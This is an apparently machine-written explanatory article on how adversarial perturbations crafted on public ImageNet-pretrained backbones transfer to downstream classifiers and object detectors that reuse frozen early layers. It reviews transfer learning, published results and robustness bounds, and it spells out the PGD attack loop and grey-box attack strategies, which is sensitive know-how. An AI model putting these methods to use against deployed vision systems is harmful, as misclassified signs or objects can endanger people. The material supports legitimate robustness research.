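# How adversarial vulnerability passes from ImageNet-pretrained networks to the models that reuse their early layers

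## Pretrained networks and adversarial images: the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfinch" or "fire truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and few developers train one from scratch. Instead, they download a network already trained on a huge collection of photographs, keep most of it, and adapt the rest to their own task, such as telling traffic signs apart or drawing boxes around pedestrians. This practice, called transfer learning, saves data and computing time. It also lets anyone inspect a large part of the finished system by downloading the same network. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a faint, carefully computed change to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. An attacker might therefore use the public part of a system to prepare an image that fools the whole system, including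 the parts the attacker cannot see.

### How a network turns pixels into features

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. Software usually divides these by 255 so they run from 0 to 1. A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 × 3. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right produces a large sum wherever a dark area meets a bright one to its right, and a sum near zero over plain wall or sky. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature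 map, is in effect a map of vertical edges. One layer applies dozens of such filters and then replaces every negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU.

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) write a simple layer of this kind as $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the image flattened into a column of numbers and $W$ is a matrix of filter weights with one row for each position of the filter. On a black-and-white image of 224 × 224 pixels, a 3 × 3 filter has 222 × 222 possible positions, so $W$ has 49,284 rows, and each row is zero except in nine places.

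The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's feature maps instead of to pixels, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. Filters in the early layers respond to edges, colours and textures. Filters in later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel, an eye or the pattern on a wing. The maps usually shrink through the network, so each number in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. The network condenses the image into a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, called its features. A last layer turns these into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

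The network learns its filters during training rather than having them designed by hand. It labels an image, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the answer was. The backpropagation algorithm then computes the gradient, the set of slopes that describe how the loss would change if each weight were raised a little. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next images.

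The usual training material is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. Learning from it takes heavy computing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, give the example of Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer network that needed two weeks on eight graphics processors. Reusing finished weights is far cheaper. In a trial of their own, they adapted a face-recognition network to 65 new people with ten pictures of each and reached 93.47% accuracy; the same architecture with random starting weights did about as well as guessing. (Some newer pretraining methods do without labels. In one of them, the masked autoencoder or MAE, the network learns by filling in hidden parts of each photograph.)

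Many recent networks are vision transformers, which do not use a sliding filter. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches, and an extra token for the whole image brings the total to 197 tokens. In the example given in *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), each token has 768 numbers. The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between all the tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. A vision transformer therefore has early and late layers too, but even its first block can combine information from opposite corners of the image.

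### Backbone, head and three ways to reuse a network

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs and is useless to someone who wants to recognise 43 traffic signs. The earlier layers are worth keeping because they detect edges and textures, which appear in most photographs. Developers therefore keep these layers, called the backbone, which turn an image into features. They then attach a new part, called the head, which turns the features into the output the task requires. For a classifier, the head can be a single layer. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) explain in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that an object detector needs more, because its added modules must both name each object and place a box around it. Researchers call the original network the pretrained model, or teacher, and the new one the downstream model, or student.

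The developer then has to decide how much of the backbone to retrain. Wang and colleagues describe a pretrained network with $N$ layers, of which the developer freezes the first $K$, leaving their weights unchanged during training. If $K = N - 1$, the developer trains only a new last layer. This is commonly called linear probing, a term that *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) also uses. It needs the least data and computing and suits a task close to the original one. With a smaller $K$, the developer also retrains the later layers, which tends to work better when the new task is less similar and there is more data. If $K = 0$, the developer retrains every layer and uses the downloaded weights only as a starting point. This is full fine-tuning, and it suits a task that differs a good deal from the original, provided the data are plentiful.

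Wang and colleagues tried all three on four tasks. Their face model started from a network trained to recognise other faces, and the other three models started from ImageNet networks. The figures are accuracies on unattacked images.

| Task | New last layer only | First K layers frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 98.55% | 98.00% (K = 14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | 88.27% | 88.22% (K = 14 of 16) | 81.72% |
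| Traffic signs (43 types) | 62.51% | 96.16% (K = 10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| Flowers (102 types) | 43.63% | 92.45% (K = 10 of 50) | 95.59% |

The iris result fits poorly with the rule about similar tasks. Close-ups of eyes look nothing like ImageNet photographs, yet freezing nearly all the layers worked best, though only by a small margin. Scarce data may be the reason, since there were just 16 training images per person. Too little data can rule out deeper retraining. When the team cut the face data from 90 pictures per person to 50 and unfroze two more layers, accuracy fell to 19.1%, while retraining only a new last layer still reached 97.69%. Many software frameworks of the time froze all but the last layer by default.

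Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a more recent compromise in which the developer keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions placed among them. One such method, LoRA, adds a small correction to the weights of a transformer's attention layers. Another, AdaptFormer, runs small modules alongside other layers of the transformer block.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to compute one

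An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. Write $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest while moving no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The network's weights stay fixed while the attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and changes the image to make the network predict that label.

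A budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets an attacker move each colour value up or down by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. Hardly anyone would notice such a change. But the attacker can move all 150,528 values at once, each in the direction that most increases the loss, and the effects add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Random noise of the same size raises the loss much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

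For a real network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (an ascent, really, since the loss goes up). Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, write out the loop in full for an attack of their own, and the ordinary version differs only in the loss:

1. Start from the clean image, usually with some random noise inside the budget.
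2. Run the network, compute the loss, and backpropagate all the way to the pixels. This gives one slope per pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Wherever the total change from the original exceeds $\varepsilon$, clip it back to $\varepsilon$. Then clip the image itself so that every value stays between 0 and 1.
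5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The update, omitting the second clip, is $\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L))$. For example, the earlier red value of 100 might have no starting noise, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If its slope is positive every time, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there because the clip undoes any move to 110. If the slope later turns negative, the value drops back to 106. Taking the sign makes sense because the budget limits each value separately, so a smaller change to one value doesn't allow a larger change to another. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

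The step size of an attack can greatly affect how robust a model appears. Li and colleagues retested a defended object detector whose developers had reported an AP50 of 41.5 under attack. AP50 is a score that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Earlier tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget. With steps a quarter of that size and the same budget, the score fell to 0.7.

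Budgets also vary between papers. Zheng and colleagues allow 10/255, Ban and Dong allow 0.05 (12.75/255), and Wang and colleagues replace the per-pixel limit with a measure of visible distortion. A larger budget makes attacks easier, as *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) also found using PGD on a network fine-tuned for handwritten digits. Success rates at different budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

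### What the attacker knows

Step 2 of the loop requires the model's weights, and some attackers have more of them than others. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, as well as by goals and capabilities. This knowledge is usually divided into three levels.

A white-box attacker has the model's full architecture and weights. White-box attacks often have success rates close to 100%, but few companies publish their finished models. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's answers. The attacker can use those answers to estimate the gradient, or to train an imitation of the model and attack that, but Arakelyan and colleagues put the usual number of queries needed at 1,000 to 100,000.

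Everything in between is grey-box. Arakelyan and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows at least the pretrained backbone, including its weights. This is the realistic case for models built by transfer learning, because the finished model may be accessible only through a company's interface, but its backbone came from a public download page and there are few popular choices. When Wang and colleagues looked at Google's cloud service, it offered InceptionV3 and the MobileNet family for image classification, and official tutorials showed which layers to freeze. They argue that keeping the pretrained model private would not help much, because an attacker could pose as a customer to get it. An attacker who does not know which backbone a company used can try to identify it by sending test images, the subject of *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021).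 This generally gets harder as the developer fine-tunes more layers.

The grey-box label covers very different attackers, though. Wang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who knows which layers the developer froze. Zheng and colleagues' attacker doesn't know this, but has the exact images that the downstream model will classify. Ban and Dong assume neither the knowledge nor the images, and their attacker may have to finish preparing the attack before the downstream model exists.

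### Attack success rate

*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling classifiers of radar images, gives the strict definition of the attack success rate:

$$\frac{\text{images the model got right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{images the model got right before the attack}}$$

Wang and colleagues follow the same principle, since they attack only images that the model had classified correctly. But Ban and Dong, Zheng and colleagues, and Arakelyan and colleagues use the term for the share of *all* test images that the model gets wrong under attack, including those it would have got wrong without the attack.

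The difference hardly matters for an accurate model, but it can dominate the result for a poor one. One downstream model in Zheng and colleagues, an MAE-pretrained transformer fine-tuned to tell aircraft types apart, classifies only 48.24% of clean images correctly, so an attack that left the images unchanged would score 51.76%. Ban and Dong ran something close to this check when they added 0.05 to the input images. They judged that the shift had little effect on the predictions, but it still scored between 12.5% and 13.8% on average across three pretrained models, and 33.75% in the worst case, again on aircraft.

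A reader can correct most of the distortion if a paper also reports clean accuracy. With clean accuracy $a$ and total error under attack $e$, the strict rate is $(a + e - 1)/a$, provided that no image goes from wrong to right. This correction barely changes the rates for strong attacks but greatly lowers those for weak ones. The 99.07% that Zheng and colleagues report for their own method on the aircraft model becomes 98.1%. In the same experiments, a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern added to every image) scored 56.16% against another aircraft model with a clean accuracy of 60.07%, which gives a strict rate of about 27%.

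## How object localisation and other tasks reuse early layers

An attacker who has downloaded a pretrained model can exploit only what a model built from it still shares with it. Object detectors nearly always share the earliest layers. Developers leave these layers unchanged because they do much the same job in any network that processes photographs, and because retraining them takes time and memory but improves accuracy little.

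### What the first layer learns, and why

Nearly all convolutional networks trained on photographs learn the same kinds of filter in their first layer. Some are Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle, and others are blobs that respond to a colour. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note that these filters appear even when the network isn't trained to classify, and that researchers who get anything else tend to suspect a bug. The last layer is specific to its task, and the team wanted to know where in between the features stop being general.

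Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first *n* layers of the A network, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top and trained those on B. If the hybrid classified B's images as well as a network trained on B from the start, the copied layers were general enough for both tasks. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the B network, so that the task stayed the same. They repeated this for every *n* from 1 to 7. Each network took about nine and a half days to train.

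Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven lowered it more. But the control networks also got worse when they were split in the middle, particularly after layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not recover that fit while the lower ones were frozen. This caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5. At layers 6 and 7, the loss came mainly from features that had become specific to A's classes.

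Two random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks, since both contain several kinds of cat. The team therefore tried a harder split, between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. Accuracy fell 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the random halves. When they fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them, the loss disappeared. After 450,000 further training steps, the random-halves networks scored 1.6% higher on average than networks trained only on the target half, B. Some influence of the original training can therefore survive a long retraining. Fine-tuning also tends to alter early layers less than late ones.

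One might guess that networks learn edge filters because they need them to recognise objects. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found evidence against this. To compare whole sets of filters, they cut small patches out of the training images and computed the patches' principal components, a set of basic patterns that add up, in varying amounts, to any patch. Colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels have 27 such patterns, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to flicker between neighbouring pixels. The energy profile of a layer records how strongly its $K$ filters $w_k$ respond to each pattern $u_i$:

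$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^\top u_i)^2$$

Copies of VGG11 trained from different random starting weights had profiles that correlated at 0.97 or more. The profiles of VGG11 and ResNet18, which has a different architecture, correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. The trained networks' profiles peaked at patterns of intermediate fineness, whereas the random starting weights responded about equally to patterns of every fineness.

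Chowers and Weiss then froze random filters in the first layer and trained the rest, and deep networks did about as well as before. They also trained networks on images with random labels, where no feature can help recognition, and the profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels. Yosinski and colleagues had seen accuracy fall quickly when they put random filters in the first two layers. But they used an older network design and tested it on ImageNet rather than on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, so the two random-filter results need not conflict.

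If usefulness isn't the reason, what is? Chowers and Weiss point to the statistics of image patches and to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. For a simplified network with one hidden layer and no ReLU, they derived the profile after $t$ training steps of size $\eta$. Leaving out constants and a small term from the starting weights, it is

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

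where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$ in the training patches. The labels do not appear in it. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $t = 1{,}000$, and take three patterns with strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The formula gives responses of about 1, 6.3 and 1. The response to the strong pattern has already reached its limit of $1/\lambda_i$, which is low. The weak pattern has a high limit, but training has barely begun to move towards it. The middle pattern therefore comes out ahead, as it does in real networks.

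The formula's profile correlated at about 0.9 with the first layers of five ImageNet networks. The formula assumes the labels are unrelated to any single pattern. When Chowers and Weiss broke that assumption by labelling images according to how much of one pattern they contained, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched.

Two layers can have the same energy profile without sharing a single filter, so separately trained networks are alike only in a loose sense. A detector with frozen early layers, however, has exactly the same weights in those layers as the published pretrained network.

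### Localisation with fixed layers: OverFeat

In the ImageNet contest of 2013, localisation meant naming the main object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. Each entry had five guesses per image, and a guess counted as correct if the label was right and the box overlapped the true one by at least half. Detection was harder, since an image could contain any number of objects, or none, and false detections lowered the score.

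Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, turned a classifier into a localiser. They trained a network on ImageNet labels, kept its feature layers, 1 to 5, exactly as they were, and trained a second network on top of them to predict boxes. The system works as follows:

1. The fixed layers turn the image into feature maps.
2. The original classifying layers look at a 5 × 5 window of the layer-5 maps and score each class.
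3. The new network looks at the same window. It has two hidden layers, of 4,096 and 1,024 units, and outputs four numbers, one for each edge of the box. Its training minimises the squared distance between these numbers and the true edges.
4. Both networks slide across the whole image, at several image sizes, and a final step merges boxes that agree.

The localisation error was 40% with a single central view, 31.5% with every position at two image sizes, and 30.0% with four sizes. The system won the contest with an error of 29.9%. Layers trained only to name objects evidently kept enough information about position to locate them. This was an easy test, though, because the contest used the same photographs for classification and localisation. Sermanet and colleagues expected that training the whole network, instead of keeping these layers fixed, would improve the predicted boxes.

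### How far down to retrain: Fast R-CNN

In *Fast R-CNN*, Girshick (2015) tested how much of the backbone a detector should retrain. His detector runs the whole image through the convolutional layers once, and a separate algorithm proposes about 2,000 candidate boxes. For each box, a pooling step takes the matching region of the last feature map and shrinks it to a small grid (7 × 7 for VGG16, the largest of his three backbones). Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then produce class probabilities and four corrections to the box. All three backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, and Girshick replaced only the final classification layer with new layers.

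An earlier detector, SPPnet, left its convolutional layers frozen because backpropagating through them was too slow. Its training took each candidate box from a different image, so every box required its own pass through most of the network. Girshick instead drew 64 boxes from each of two images, so that boxes from the same image shared computation. This made training fast enough to retrain the convolutional layers and see whether it helped.

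He used mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, which rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes. These are his results for VGG16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a detection benchmark with 20 kinds of object:

| Layers retrained | Convolutional layers frozen | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 13 of 13 | 61.4% |
| From conv3_1 up | 4 of 13 | 66.9% |
| From conv2_1 up | 2 of 13 | 67.2% |

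Freezing all the convolutional layers lowered the score by 5.5 points, so the later ones needed to adapt. Retraining the third and fourth layers (the conv2 group) as well added only 0.3 points and lengthened training from 9.5 to 12.5 hours, so Girshick chose to retrain only from conv3_1 up. He could not test retraining the first two layers of VGG16 because it needed more memory than the graphics processor had. In his two smaller networks, retraining the first layer made no meaningful difference, and he called that layer "generic and task independent".

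### What detection libraries freeze by default

Most developers now build detectors with a software library, whose default settings determine which layers are frozen. The usual backbone is a ResNet, which starts with a convolution called the stem, followed by four groups of layers called residual stages.

Detectron2 counts these as five stages and freezes two by default, which a comment in its source code identifies as the stem and one residual stage. In torchvision, PyTorch's vision library, the standard Faster R-CNN detector (a successor to Fast R-CNN that proposes its own candidate boxes) loads an ImageNet backbone and retrains three of its five parts, which are the last three according to the code in Debian's *backbone_utils.py*. If the developer loads no pretrained weights, the same code trains all five.

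In MMDetection's *Learn about Configs*, the example for Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object's shape, freezes one stage. MMDetection counts only the four residual stages. But according to *Freeze layers*, from the manual of its sister library MMYOLO, the setting covers that stage and everything before it, so the stem is presumably frozen too. The exception is *Using Pretrained Backbones*, from the manual of detrex, a library of transformer-based detectors. Its example ResNet-50 freezes only the stem, which detrex counts as the first stage.

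| Library | Setting | Frozen part of the ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Detectron2 | `FREEZE_AT = 2` | Stem and first residual stage |
| PyTorch (torchvision) | `trainable_backbone_layers = 3` | Stem and first residual stage |
| MMDetection (example) | `frozen_stages = 1` | Stem and first residual stage |
| detrex (example) | `freeze_at = 1` | Stem |

In a ResNet-50, the stem and first residual stage contain 10 of the 49 convolutions on the main path but less than 1% of the backbone's weights. Every image passes through these frozen layers before reaching the rest of the detector.

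Some settings in the retrained stages also stay fixed. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map using a stored average and spread. When torchvision's standard Faster R-CNN starts from pretrained weights, it locks the batch normalisation steps throughout the backbone. The MMDetection example also keeps the stored averages and spreads fixed. An attacker can't be sure a model uses these defaults, since a developer can change them in a line or two, but they are a sensible first guess.

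### Freezing the whole backbone

In *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection* (2022), Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin showed that whether fully freezing the backbone makes a detector worse depends on the rest of the detector, whereas Girshick's result had suggested that it always does. They froze every layer of ImageNet backbones, trained the rest of the detector on COCO (a detection dataset with 118,000 training images and 80 object categories), and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning.

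The three detectors below share a ResNet-101 backbone. FPN, or feature pyramid network, combines feature maps from different depths so the detector can find both small and large objects. NAS-FPN is a larger version, and Cascade adds a series of heads, each refining the previous head's boxes.

| Detector | Weights left to train with backbone frozen | mAP, fine-tuned | mAP, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
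| FPN | 21.9 million | 48.6 | 42.1 |
| NAS-FPN | 40.9 million | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| NAS-FPN + Cascade | 71.3 million | 51.1 | 51.8 |

(COCO's mAP averages over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it runs much lower than PASCAL's. Girshick's own detector scored 35.9% on COCO images by the PASCAL measure and 19.7% by COCO's.)

Freezing lowered the small detector's score by 6.5 points, slightly more than the drop Girshick had found, but raised the largest detector's score a little. With EfficientNet-B7, a stronger backbone, freezing raised the detection score by 0.9 points on COCO and by 2.2 on LVIS, a dataset of 1,203 classes, many with few examples. It also improved the score for outlining objects, by 0.7 points on COCO and 2.5 on LVIS.

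Vasconcelos and colleagues think that fine-tuning degrades useful features that the detector can't relearn from the scarcer detection data. ImageNet has about ten times as many images as COCO. Their results by class fit this explanation, since in one LVIS experiment freezing raised the score by 2.9 points for rare classes and by only 0.1 for frequent ones. They also emphasise the capacity of the parts that remain trainable, but the number of weights alone can't explain the results. The two fully connected layers that Girshick retrained on top of his frozen VGG16 have nearly 120 million weights, more than any detector in the table, and freezing still lowered his score by 5.5 points. The design of the trainable part probably matters as well, and the backbone and the amount of detection data may too.

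Adding residual adapters, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, to the frozen ResNet-101 improved on freezing alone, raising the largest detector's score from 51.8 to 53.0.

Developers with enough computing power could also train a detector without downloading pretrained weights. After 600 passes through the COCO data, the FPN detector reached 48.4 from random starting weights, almost the same as the 48.6 it reached when fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The larger detectors scored somewhat lower without pretraining, and the largest reached 50.4.

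### From ImageNet classifiers to self-supervised backbones

Common libraries still default to ImageNet backbones, but the most accurate detectors now use backbones trained on more data. In 2022, Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced ImageNet with JFT-300M, a collection of more than 300 million labelled images, and their largest frozen detector improved from 51.8 to 52.8. *detrex* (2023), the paper behind the library of the same name, reports a gain of 1.2 points from pretraining a small vision transformer on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, instead of the standard one. The best detector in its comparison used a very large backbone and scored 65.0 on COCO.

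*DINOv3* (2025) describes a backbone trained by self-supervised learning, which means it learns without labels. For detection, its developers froze all 7 billion of the backbone's weights and trained only a detector of 100 million weights on top. It scored 65.6 on COCO, or 66.1 when they combined predictions from several altered copies of each image. They believe it is the first competitive detector with a frozen backbone. The best of the frozen detectors of 2022 scored 57.0, slightly below the 59.1 of a leading fine-tuned system of the time, which also used extra training data.

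DINOv3's backbone is a vision transformer trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so findings about the early layers of ImageNet convolutional networks may not apply to it. But anyone who downloads the backbone has nearly 99% of the finished detector's weights, a much larger share than for a ResNet with a frozen stem.

The DINOv3 detector also scored well, at 66.4, on COCO-O, a test set of unusual pictures such as sketches and cartoons. Its developers credit the backbone's robustness, which here means robustness to changes of style and setting. COCO-O contains no adversarial perturbations, so the score is weak evidence of how the detector would fare against an attacker.

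## Why a disturbance in shared layers can reach the new model's output

A downstream model can be written as $h(g(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $g$ the shared layers and $h$ the new ones. An attacker who has downloaded the pretrained model knows $g$ but not $h$. Because $h$ receives only the features $g(x)$, the attacker can use $g$ to find changes to the image that alter those features, and so gain some control over what $h$ outputs.

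### Equal features give equal outputs

If two images $x$ and $x'$ have the same features, so that $g(x) = g(x')$, then $h(g(x)) = h(g(x'))$ for every possible $h$, whether it is a classifier, a box predictor or a head that nobody has trained yet. Wang and colleagues built their attack on this fact. If an altered photograph of a cat produces the same values at the last frozen layer as a photograph of a dog, the downstream model must give both the same label. The argument holds as long as every path from the image to the output passes through $g$. Some networks, such as ResNet-50, have shortcut connections that skip layers, but each block of layers still takes its input only from the block before.

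An attacker can rarely match another image's early features exactly. A single filter can give the same response to different inputs. For example, a filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) over four pixels outputs 0.2 for both (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3). But a layer has dozens of filters, and the two images would have to produce the same response from every filter at every position. Early layers also keep most of the detail in a picture, so images with identical early features usually look nearly identical. An attacker limited to small perturbations can at best bring the features close.

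### Close features limit the output gap

How close is close enough depends on how strongly $h$ can amplify a difference. Let $L$ be a number such that $h$ never enlarges a gap between two sets of features by more than a factor of $L$. Then

$$\|h(g(x')) - h(g(x))\| \le L\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|$$

If $L$ is 3 and the features differ by 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.3.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved results of this kind for heads with a single linear layer. Such a head computes the score of class $j$ as $W_j \cdot g(x)$, where $W_j$ is a list of weights. Suppose class $y$ wins, beating class $j$ by a margin $m_j$. If the features move by $d$, that margin changes by $(W_y - W_j)\cdot d$, which is at most $\|W_y - W_j\|\,\|d\|$. The label therefore stays the same as long as

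$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| < \min_{j \ne y} \frac{m_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|}$$

Nern and colleagues use this inequality to identify images whose label no attack within the budget can change. An attacker can use it too, because the proof holds for any two images. Let $x$ be a picture from the class the attacker wants. Any image whose features are within the stated distance of $x$'s features gets the same label as $x$. With a margin of 2 and a weight difference of 4, for example, that distance is 0.5. The attacker can't compute the distance without knowing the head, but bringing the features closer makes it more likely that they fall within it.

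Pushing features away from the clean ones is not guaranteed to change the output, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on that change. If the features are two numbers and the head uses only the first, an attacker can move the second by 1,000 without affecting the output. Nern and colleagues put linear heads on a backbone trained on perturbed images, a defence called adversarial training, and tested it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Only 13.4% of the images met their condition for guaranteed robustness, and all of those withstood the attack. But 42.2% of the test images kept the right label under attack, so more than a quarter of the test set did so without meeting the condition. A similar limit on the rise in loss was even looser. Across six pairings of backbone and task, it was 12 to 55 times the rise that the attacks achieved.

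The distance the features can move is still informative. For one adversarially trained ImageNet backbone, Nern and colleagues measured the largest feature shift an attacker could cause, averaged over each task's images. The shift was 2.75 on the Intel Image dataset, where accuracy under attack was 85.3%. It was 15.7 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 16%, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), where accuracy was 0%. The backbone's features were far less stable on images unlike those it was trained on. The size of the head's weights also matters because it sets $L$. On a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100, penalising large weights in the head reduced the rise in loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.74 to 0.46.

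All these results are for linear heads. When a detector shares only its first few layers, $h$ contains nearly the whole network, and its $L$ can be as large as the product of its layers' amplification factors. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the difference could grow by a factor of up to 1,024. A near match in the early features therefore guarantees very little about the output. But the same amplification can turn a small disturbance in the early layers into a wrong answer.

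### A worked example with four pixels

A filter with weights $w = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, applied to the pixel values (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45), gives the response $z = 0.55 - 0.45 + 0.55 - 0.45 = 0.2$. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05. The attacker follows the signs of $w$, raising the first and third pixels by 0.05 and lowering the other two by the same amount. The pixels become (0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40) and the response doubles to 0.4. Raising all four pixels by 0.05 would leave the response at 0.2, because the changes would cancel out.

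Raising this filter's output $z$ from 0.2 to 0.4 can affect two different heads. A classifier that outputs "striped" when $z$ is above 0.3 switches to "striped", and a head that places the left edge of a box at $100 + 40z$ pixels moves that edge from 108 to 116. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about either head to cause these changes. However, the same disturbance wouldn't affect a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 or a head that doesn't use this filter.

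If the developer fine-tunes the filter, the attacker's perturbation no longer matches it exactly. The table shows the effect of the same perturbation on the original filter and on two altered versions.

| Filter | Clean response | Attacked response | Shift | Movement of box edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 pixels |
| (0.9, −1.1, 1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 pixels |
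| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 4 pixels |

Small adjustments to two weights leave the shift at 0.2, while reversing the last sign halves it. A short calculation gives the general rule. Call the new weights $w'$ and the perturbation $\delta$, with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$. The shift is $w\cdot\delta$ before fine-tuning and $w'\cdot\delta$ afterwards, so

$$|w'\cdot\delta - w\cdot\delta| = \Big|\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,\delta_i\Big| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w'_i - w_i|$$

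The shift can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the summed absolute change in the weights. In the second row of the table that sum is 0.2, so the shift could have changed by up to 0.01, but the two adjustments canceled. In the third row the sum is 2, so the limit is 0.1, and the shift fell by exactly that much. To remove the shift entirely, fine-tuning would have to change the weights by a total of at least 4, the sum of the original weights' absolute values. For a frozen layer the sum is zero, so the shift carries over unchanged.

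This rule covers one filter's response before ReLU. If the clean response were −0.5, a shift of 0.2 would bring it to −0.3. ReLU would output zero in both cases, so the disturbance would not pass through that filter. Weight changes in later layers can also add up in ways the rule doesn't capture.

The filter with the reversed sign is no more robust than the original. An attacker who knew the new weights would raise the fourth pixel instead of lowering it and get a shift of 0.2 again. Fine-tuning can therefore protect a model against perturbations made on the pretrained network without making it harder to attack directly. Studies that measure only one kind of attack can seem to contradict studies that measure the other.

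### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks learn easily disturbed filters because fragile patterns can be very good predictors. The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker may make to each image. A useful feature that is not robust is called a non-robust feature. For example, if the striped filter's response averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, it helps a classifier, but an attacker who can shift the response by 0.2 in either direction can swap the two averages. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network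 will use such a feature as readily as a robust one, such as the shape of an ear.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
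4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on normal photographs with their true labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. In a harder version, all images of each class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently associated with the wrong class. The network still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% when trained on the original images. The perturbations must have carried patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

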